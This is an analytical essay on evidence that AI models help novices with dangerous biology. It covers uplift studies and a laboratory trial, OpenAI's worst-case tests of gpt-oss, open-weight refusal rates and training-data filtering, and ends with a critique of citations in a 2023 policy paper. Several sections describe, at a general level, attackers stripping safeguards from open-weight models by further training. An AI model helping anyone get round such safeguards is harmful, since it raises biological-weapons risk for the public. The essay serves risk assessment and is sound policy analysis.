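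Ten people without scientific training, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and sociology, answered the virology questions and took most of the other written tests. They alternated between using AI models and using only the internet, so the comparison did not depend on who was in which group. They had up to 90 minutes for each virology question. When allowed models, they could choose among several, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

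The beginners got 27.7% of the virology questions right with the models and 5.1% without them. The lower figure is close to chance, because tossing a coin for each statement would get a five-statement question fully right about 3% of the time and a four-statement question about 6% of the time. Without the models, the beginners apparently learned almost nothing they could use from up to an hour and a half of searching the web.

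This is some of the best evidence that models can pass 1a3orn's substitution test. The answers may well be on the internet, but these people could not find and combine them. The study's main weakness is its small number of participants. Some of them also had experience testing language models, so they may have used the models better than most beginners would.

The beginners with models also outscored the virologists, who got 22.2%. This comparison is less fair because the virologists had at most half an hour per question.

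Across all eight sets of tasks, beginners' success rate rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The study reports that models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and is larger than the ratio of the success rates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* both repeat 4.16 as a gain in accuracy.

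Models gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where people with only the internet scored 58% and people with models scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on, and suspected that this removed most of the benefit of a model. If so, much of a model's value to a beginner comes from finding and explaining the right literature. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so the result may be unreliable.

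The study's evidence about safeguards is weaker than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That figure is the share of participants whose written comments showed no sign of such difficulty, and some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The virology questions also exclude explicitly hazardous material, so a well-designed safeguard should have let many of them through.

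### Why the models did better alone

On most tests with available data, the best model working alone outscored the people who were using models. In a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49% and beginners with models scored 25%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 originally scored 43.8%, while beginners who could consult it scored 27.7%.

A person who copied o3's answers should have scored about as well as o3. But according to the study, 83% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. A person with no knowledge of virology has little basis for deciding which model is right. In the study, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. All-or-nothing marking would have sharply lowered the scores of those who deferred less, since changing one correct judgement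 out of five makes the whole answer wrong.

Some participants probably also chose weaker models or asked poor questions. Whatever the causes, a model's own score poorly predicts how well a beginner will do with it. The gap may narrow as people learn to use the models, or as models become reliable enough that copying their answers is the obvious strategy.

Copying an answer works less well in a laboratory, where a person has to carry it out physically and may not find out for days that it was wrong. Participants in the question study were also overconfident. Those with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

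### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. It randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

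The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three were "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. Active Site kept the tasks biologically unconnected for safety, so nobody went through the process from start to finish.

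Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. Their only teaching was safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models. Those given AI access could use the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Active Site blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of that group's 76 members admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

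The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. Active Site had also preregistered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. That avoided an argument like the one over the choice of test that followed OpenAI's trial of GPT-4. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

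| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Smaller laboratory studies had been no more decisive. Anthropic's study had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot with ten participants, found a trend in favour of AI but was far too small to confirm it.

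### Nine people who finished

The percentages in the last row of the table represent five people who finished with only the internet and four who finished with models. If two more model users had finished, their group would have had the higher percentage.

Because so few people finished, only a very large benefit could have reached statistical significance. Five people in the internet-only group finished, so 13 of the 77 model users (17%) would have had to finish for the difference to be significant. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so using a model might have cut a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

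Active Site chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the model group would finish. Completion rates were lower than expected, and Active Site calculated that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other people had also expected more completions. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results. The median forecast for the completion rate was 12% in the internet-only group and 27% in the group with models. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it.

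Although the null result does not show that models were useless, it does show that they were less useful to beginners than many experts had believed. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to about 17% of model users finishing, well below the median forecast of 27%.

### Pooling the five tasks

The separate tasks had many more successes than the full sequence, so they offered a better chance of detecting a modest benefit. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range and about an 86% probability that AI helped at all.

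This interval happens to have the same upper limit as the one for the main comparison, so the pooled estimate does little to strengthen the case against a large benefit. Its lower limit is more informative, because it makes it unlikely that models seriously held beginners back. The best guess also moves from slight harm to modest help.

Small gains on single tasks could also compound. If a model made success at each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The researchers' estimate for the three core tasks was much lower, at 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

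The pooled analysis is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The researchers devised it after the fact, participants chose which tasks to spend time on, and they had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus.

Among the individual tasks, the clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but became significant (p = 0.025) when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. Both p-values come from a one-sided test, and the researchers did not correct them for testing several tasks. Excluding people who missed sessions also weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

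The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The results still suggest that models helped people get started and get further, which could matter for someone with more than eight weeks.

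### Tacit knowledge as an explanation

The question study and the laboratory trial used much the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in model ability cannot by itself explain the different results. An obvious explanation is tacit knowledge. People taking a question test need to know what to do next, but in a laboratory they also have to do it by hand.

The participants' reports support this. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the weeks, participants with access to models came to think less of them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped.

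But the models did well on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure tacit knowledge. The contradiction goes away if the term covers different kinds of knowledge. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes "weak" tacit knowledge, which an expert could write down but usually doesn't, from "somatic" knowledge, which is closer to muscle memory. Jasper Götting, one of the researchers behind the test, suggested to Transformer that people call some knowledge tacit because they can't hold all the scattered pieces in their heads without years of experience. A model can hold those pieces, so it can have a great deal of weak tacit knowledge without being able to give anyone somatic knowledge.

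Physical skill alone doesn't explain the results very well, though. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye for healthy cells. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded, and models seemed to help most on this task. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, even though part of that task is desk work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined that desk work using the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the participants with models. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right pieces, but many of the 56 had asked for other pieces as well. Only 12 people eventually succeeded, so the count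 had made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four had used an unsuitable method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes were 41% of this group, compared with 21% of those in the original count. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, had also told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

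The reanalysis shows that bad advice was a serious obstacle, but it is harder to say how much good advice would have helped. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 model users (32%) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly were likely to be better at lab work as well. A difference of that size would still be a substantial benefit, whereas the actual trial found no benefit on this task.

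Beginners also had trouble getting good advice from the models. Unlike experts, they may not know which details to give a model or notice when its reply is incomplete. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have solved the problem.

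Tacit knowledge is therefore probably part of why the tests and the trial disagree, but it explains less than the first reports of the trial suggested. How much it explains matters for predicting what newer models will do, because better models can correct wrong advice fairly quickly but can do less about poor manual skill.

Jia and colleagues argue that even the physical skills are a weak barrier. They think beginners can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter a yearly competition in engineering organisms. Most of those people had teachers, so these examples are weak evidence about someone working alone. In the trial, which is better evidence on that point, most beginners learned to measure liquids accurately and grow cells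 within eight weeks, but only about 6% completed all the core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

### The missing trial of 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The recent trial of Beam tested written plans. Rodriguez and colleagues found consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of them and cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but a beginner needs more than correct answers from a model.

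Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the trial would find. Once the forecasters knew the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of people with 2026 models would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the models the first time and may have overcorrected, especially because models have tended to improve on benchmarks faster than forecasters expect.

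The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result; 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. They also said they would become more worried if a later trial found a large benefit. These estimates are opinions about a rare event, but they suggest that the trial reassured a minority of these informed people.

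Repeating Active Site's trial would not be especially expensive. METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff include one of the trial's senior authors, put the cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Time and skilled staff were harder to find. The trial took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and using quicker question tests for models released in between.

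That schedule depends on the developer being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a danger. METR acknowledges that this isn't possible after an irreversible release, such as that of an open-weight model. A trial of such a model would have to come before release, and its eight weeks of laboratory work and months of preparation would take far longer than the few days or weeks that companies usually leave between finishing a model and its planned launch.

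## Tests of open-weight models with their safeguards removed

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers altered the model as an attacker might and gave the altered version written tests of biological knowledge. Such tests take far less time than a laboratory trial. They are also more relevant to the dispute over open weights than most of the studies cited in it, which examined hosted chatbots.

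### The worst case for gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the released version of a model, which a determined attacker would modify. They set out to estimate the maximum capability someone could get from gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity.

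The researchers assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they removed the model's safeguards without harming its general abilities, then trained it further on biology and on using a web browser. A novice probably could not have assembled some of the training material, so the researchers treated the result as an upper limit on what a novice could achieve. But a novice could also download a version that someone more skilled had altered and shared.

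One of the tests, which OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, requires long answers about the five stages of an attack. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the experts' level of about 20%. A developer that tested only the release version would have learned nothing from this test about what the model knew.

The altered model still fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created extra training material for that skill.

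### Scores at or below o3

OpenAI compared altered gpt-oss with a non-refusing version of its own closed model, o3, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four in-house biology tests, altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three. On four more tests run by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI writes in the paper's abstract that altered gpt-oss "underperforms" o3, which is accurate for the in-house tests but overstates the difference on SecureBio's.

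Altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models. It clearly beat all three rivals on one troubleshooting test, and it scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests than the DeepSeek model with web browsing. But the researchers altered only their own model, and an attacker could have trained a rival in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates what the release of gpt-oss added. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the release version without web browsing.

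OpenAI justified the release largely on these results. It had judged o3 below its "High" level for biology. Altered gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, and people could already download models that were nearly as good. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what was available.

The argument depends on o3 having been safe enough, and the evidence on that is mixed. Access to o3 and similar models greatly helped beginners answer written virology questions but made no measurable difference to how many beginners completed the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. An altered gpt-oss might have similar effects.

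OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent a precautionary High rating a few weeks earlier but did not include it in the comparison, so the paper doesn't show how far gpt-oss was from the first system OpenAI treated as potentially dangerous.

No people took part in the tests, so they did not measure how much the models would help someone who already had the internet. They are better evidence of marginal risk relative to other models, which OpenAI had to judge when it decided whether to release. But marginal risk can mislead when each developer assesses it separately, because small increases add up. If five companies in turn release models that each score three points higher than the best open-weight model before them, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, although together they have raised the top score by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider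 a model's absolute risk as well.

They also acknowledged that an attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they had, for example by restoring documents that OpenAI had filtered from its training data. Few other developers have tested their models as thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four approaches to testing that account for the particular risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family had been tested using all four approaches, and most had been tested using none.

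### RAND and SaferAI on newer models

Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models in a more recent study. In the October 2026 interview that RAND published, she said that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier (the most advanced) models, and that many capable actors could afford to remove the safeguards. She did not name the models or the biology tests, or give any scores, so it is unclear from the interview how large any gap was.

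The choice of tests matters because many are now too easy for the models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in such tests no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's question tests. Two models that both answer nearly all the easy questions will look alike even if one is much better at the difficult ones, which may matter more to an attacker.

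An open-weight model that matches frontier models is also only as worrying as those models are. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She was discussing AI in biology generally, including specialised drug-discovery tools as well as chatbots.

More detail is public about GLM-5.2, a 2026 open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

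SaferAI used Z.ai's hosted service, so it tested the model with whatever protections the company had in place. Those protections blocked nothing on these tasks, so an attacker would not have needed to remove them. Someone who ran the weights on their own machine would also avoid any filters on Z.ai's servers. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, SaferAI did not train the model further to make it more capable, so its results show what an ordinary customer could get. A well-funded attacker might get more.

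The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some. This finding is milder than SaferAI's, but the two are compatible if CAISI's questions were more obviously dangerous than SaferAI's tasks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

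A model's refusal rate depends heavily on its developer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 open and closed models from ten developers, using questions that a model should decline to answer for the general public. The highest and lowest refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points. A company can correct a low refusal rate in a closed model, but even a high refusal rate in an open-weight model provides little protection against someone prepared to alter the model.

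In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company was worried about hacking, not biology. A developer could run many question-and-answer tests in two weeks, but not a laboratory trial.

### A lag of about four months

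In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

The true lag is probably longer. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a science newsletter, pointed out that Epoch used a generous definition of catching up. Epoch repeated its calculation on many random resamplings of the data and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Epoch also cannot include some of the strongest closed models, because companies keep them private.

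The index measures general ability, and the lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it instead found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than overall. It judged the model similar to a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability, but to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. SaferAI's finding of "a few months" is more relevant to biology, but it describes a single model.

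Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent received their precautionary ratings in May and July 2025. If the rough four-month lag applied to biology, open-weight models would have caught up with both by November 2025, or by March 2026 if the lag were twice as long. CAISI's comparison also suggests that they have caught up, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model released five months after ChatGPT agent.

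Anyone can therefore probably download a model with about the same general ability as the first systems that companies placed under stricter biological safeguards, and run it without those safeguards. A closed model's refusal now does little to keep that level of help from a technically capable person. Banning new releases would not recall the models already available, and another model of similar ability adds little risk. The case for restriction is stronger for the first open model to cross a higher threshold, such as Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons.

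These models do not necessarily enable a beginner to make a weapon. If a closed model's rating is precautionary, the danger of an open-weight model that matches it is equally uncertain, and the open-weight model may have less biological knowledge. The lag behind closed models is an average over past releases, so it could lengthen if the leading developers of open-weight models stopped publishing their best work.

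The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the lag in cybersecurity as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. The lag is less reassuring in biology, because preparing vaccines or better screening of DNA orders could easily take longer than four months, while a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it.

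### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning dangerous biology. Soice and colleagues had recommended this after the MIT classroom exercise, and 1a3orn had argued that, if it worked, companies could publish weights with much less worry.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a watch list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a second program in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

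The researchers measured the effect mainly with a public multiple-choice test on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. They had trained the unfiltered model until it got about 50% of the questions right, where guessing would get 25%. The filtered models scored much lower on the test but no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training, for as many as 10,000 steps on text about biological threats. People can usually undo other safeguards in a few hundred steps or fewer.

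This is good evidence that filtering reduces a model's biological knowledge, because the researchers changed the data and kept the design of the models the same. But the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive with the best models of that size. A much larger model might piece together more from what the filter missed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cautions that a lower score on such a test does not show that a dangerous ability is completely gone.

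A more serious weakness was that the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied or a search tool found. O'Brien and colleagues added other defences, but none withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

Filtering might reduce the help available to beginners much more than the help available to experts. A trained biologist who already knows which papers to read could give them to a filtered model and ask for explanations. A beginner would have to find the papers first, and the beginners in the study by SecureBio and Scale AI learned almost nothing useful from the web on their own. Researchers could test this effect on beginners by giving them web access and either a filtered or an unfiltered version of the same model.

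OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss looks less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. They concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

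The two studies are compatible. Halving the biology in a model's training data may still leave many copies of every important fact, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant documents. OpenAI also compared two models that differed in other ways. Its result is a reason to doubt partial filtering, but only weak evidence against thorough filtering.

More recent work supports filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites 2026 research in which undoing the filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power. It also describes an alternative in which developers concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of a model during training and delete that part before release. Developers can then keep a complete version for vetted researchers, which would reduce the harm to legitimate science.

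The paper concerns models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left the genomes or proteins of many viruses out of the training data. Further training on the missing genomes has improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities. But nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without this filtering, so it is unclear how much protection the filtering provided or how much of that protection the further training removed.

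Developers also have to filter training data before they know how capable the model will be. A company that waits for a worrying test result would have to train the model again from the beginning, which costs far more than adding refusals. And one company's filter doesn't affect the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded, so it would reduce risk mainly in future models that are more capable than those.

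## Tracing the biosecurity citations in a 2023 policy paper

When policy organisations first called for limits on open-weight models, nobody had published tests like those OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss, so writers had to rely on statements by AI companies, a few essays and one classroom exercise at MIT. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues drew on all of these in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) to argue that some future models would be too dangerous to release. In November 2023, 1a3orn followed every biosecurity citation they could find in that paper and concluded in *Propaganda or Science* that the citations gave readers "an illusion of evidence".

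1a3orn was right that the sources were weak, but too harsh about how the paper used them. In most of the sentences that cite them, the paper claims only that something could happen, though in a few it claims more than the sources do. Several of the citations lead back to the same classroom exercise.

### What the paper argued

The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and had 22 authors, not all of whom necessarily endorsed every claim. They used "open-source" to mean that a model's architecture and weights are public. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm for most software and AI so far. They expected this to change for some "highly capable" models, meaning ones that perform well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better.

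The paper discusses five kinds of malicious use: biological and chemical weapons, influence operations, surveillance, scams and cyberattacks. Its argument could therefore hold without the biology, although the executive summary gives biological and chemical weapons as its first example of an extreme risk.

Seger and colleagues made five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should recognise that some models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first.
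2. Developers should assess the risks before a release, including what someone could do by fine-tuning the model.
3. They should consider alternatives, such as releasing a model in stages or giving access to vetted researchers.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on which parts of a model are safe to release, and when.
5. Governments should enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, for example through liability law, licensing or fines.

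The authors did not say which of these legal tools governments should choose. They summed up their position as "make open-source decisions with care".

1a3orn described this as an argument for banning powerful open-source models, and elsewhere wrote of criminalising them. The first description is partly fair, because a licensing system is a ban for anyone who can't get a licence, and the paper says explicitly that some models should not be released. But any restriction would depend on a risk assessment, and the paper discusses administrative penalties, not criminal ones.

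### Background papers on automated science

Seger and colleagues wrote that current models had "shown nascent capabilities in aiding and automating scientific research", especially with specialised tools. They cited two papers about systems that use a language model to plan and carry out chemistry. One system, ChemCrow, had 17 expert-designed tools. The claim is modest, and the two papers support it.

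The next sentence makes the stronger claim that models may "therefore" reduce the expertise people need for dual-use research (research that can be used for good or harm), including work on viruses. 1a3orn replied that anyone able to set up a system like ChemCrow probably doesn't need the language model. That is a good point about the people who build such systems, but a weaker one about the people who use them, because an expert can build a system once and publish it for everyone else. A better objection is that success in automating chemistry is weak evidence that a model can help a beginner work with viruses.

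Another background source was a statement issued after a meeting convened by Helena Biosecurity, a project of a think tank. Seger and colleagues cited it for "pressing concerns" that AI might soon present extreme biological risks. According to *Propaganda or Science*, the statement relied mostly on government documents, so it showed that people were worried but not that their worries were justified. The citation is still accurate, because Seger and colleagues' sentence claims only that the concerns exist.

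The same applies to a bill in the US Congress, which the paper mentions as a sign that lawmakers were taking the threat seriously. The bill would have had the government study the risk, a sensible step when no one knows how large it is.

### Statements by OpenAI and Anthropic

The paper cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 twice. Seger and colleagues wrote that pre-release tests had shown GPT-4 could "re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds". In the passage 1a3orn quoted from the card, OpenAI reported that a version without safeguards "readily re-engineered some biochemical compounds that were publicly available online".

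1a3orn thought this was, if anything, evidence that GPT-4 posed no threat beyond that of the internet. That goes too far, because a public compound can still be beyond the reach of a beginner with a search engine, and the quoted passage doesn't cover how such a person would have done. A commenter who looked at the fuller passage in the card thought it supported both 1a3orn's point about the internet and the policy paper's claim. Both can be true, because the citing sentence describes what GPT-4 did, not whether anyone would need GPT-4 to do it.

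The second citation is about a red-teamer who used GPT-4 to find a "novel, unpatented molecule" and order it to their house. 1a3orn explained that the red team had given the model a long prompt and four extra tools, including one for planning chemical synthesis, and that the chemicals resembled a cancer drug. OpenAI had offered the example as a sign that the same method might work for more dangerous ones.

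1a3orn's account leaves out some context. The policy paper uses the example to illustrate a sentence about the added risk of combining a language model with specialised tools, so it does not hide the role of the tools. But it omits the cancer drug, and because the example appears under the heading "Biological and chemical weapons development", many readers will imagine a poison.

The paper is less careful with Anthropic's tests. In an early section, Seger and colleagues quoted Anthropic's finding that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person more than the internet alone, along with the caveat that the effect was "likely small today". A few pages later they wrote that testing of Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks". They cited the same Anthropic post and a newspaper report on Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive.

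Someone who read only the later sentence would conclude that the testers had found a significant danger in Claude 2. Anthropic was more worried about models two or three years away, and the authors knew this because they had quoted it. They also did not tell readers that Anthropic had published its conclusions without the data. 1a3orn considered the missing data the main weakness of the paper's best evidence.

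### Sandbrink's essay

1a3orn found only two sources in the paper that looked like scientific support for the claim that language models could increase the risk of biological weapons. One was Sandbrink's essay *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). It distinguished language models, which make existing knowledge easier to use, from biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and help design new proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink thought language models would mainly let more people misuse biology, while design tools would mainly increase the harm the most skilled groups could do.

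Sandbrink argued from past weapons programmes that had failed partly for lack of knowledge, and did no experiments. The lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had a PhD in virology but apparently misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working with. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a food microbiologist who tried to learn about biological weapons as he went. Iraq's programme had the equipment for one stage of production but failed at it, probably because it lacked the expertise. Sandbrink suggested that a language model might have helped with problems like these.

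1a3orn dismissed this as speculation. It is speculative to say what a chatbot would have done for Aum Shinrikyo, but the failures themselves are evidence on 1a3orn's second test, which is whether attackers are held back by a lack of the help a model could give. In these cases, a lack of knowledge seems to have been part of the obstacle. Three examples can't show that it was usually the main one, and none of these scientists was a beginner.

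Sandbrink also argued that a chatbot could encourage more people to attempt an attack by making it seem achievable. 1a3orn found this "somewhat humorous", since online videos and textbooks could create the same impression. But Sandbrink gave the example of al-Qaeda, which began serious work on anthrax only after American officials had spoken publicly about the danger of bioterrorism. If that is why it began, perceptions do matter, but the example is also awkward for biosecurity researchers because it means public warnings encouraged al-Qaeda.

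Seger and colleagues cited Sandbrink's essay for the claim that highly capable models could make it "easier for non-experts to access known biological weapons". In the version that 1a3orn quoted, Sandbrink called it "an open question" how much better language models were than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects. He described the risks as "still largely speculative" and asked for careful experiments.

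Another version of the essay is less cautious, stating in its abstract that language models can already supply information that might have made past weapons programmes succeed. The policy paper lists a version from August 2023, and 1a3orn did not say which version the quotations came from. How much less cautious the policy paper is than the essay therefore depends partly on which version of the essay one reads.

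In either version, the essay is a reasonable source for a claim about what models could do. 1a3orn had expected the citation to lead to stronger evidence, as many readers of a policy paper would. A number in brackets looks the same whether it refers to an experiment or to one researcher's argument. The words "Sandbrink argues that" would have prevented the misunderstanding.

### One exercise behind several citations

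The other scientific source was the MIT classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues. Seger and colleagues cited it together with Sandbrink's essay for the claim that models may reduce "the human expertise required to carry-out dual-use scientific research". The students in the exercise collected information and reported how hard it had been to get, but they carried out no research. The exercise is evidence that chatbots gave beginners relevant information, but it doesn't show that beginners now need less expertise, because nobody measured how far the students would have got without a chatbot.

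The same two citations appear in the discussion of the first recommendation, where the authors wrote that models too dangerous to release "may include those that can materially assist development of biological and chemical weapons". 1a3orn treated this as a claim that language models could provide such help, but it means only that a model might be too dangerous to release if it could. Hardly anyone would dispute that, and it needs no source. Citing two sources for it suggests that researchers have shown that such models are coming.

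The two sources also look more independent than they are, because Sandbrink relied on the exercise for part of his argument. Readers could reach it by at least four routes:

- The policy paper cites the exercise directly, in two places.
- It cites Sandbrink, who cites the exercise.
- It cites the Helena statement, which also cites the exercise, according to 1a3orn.
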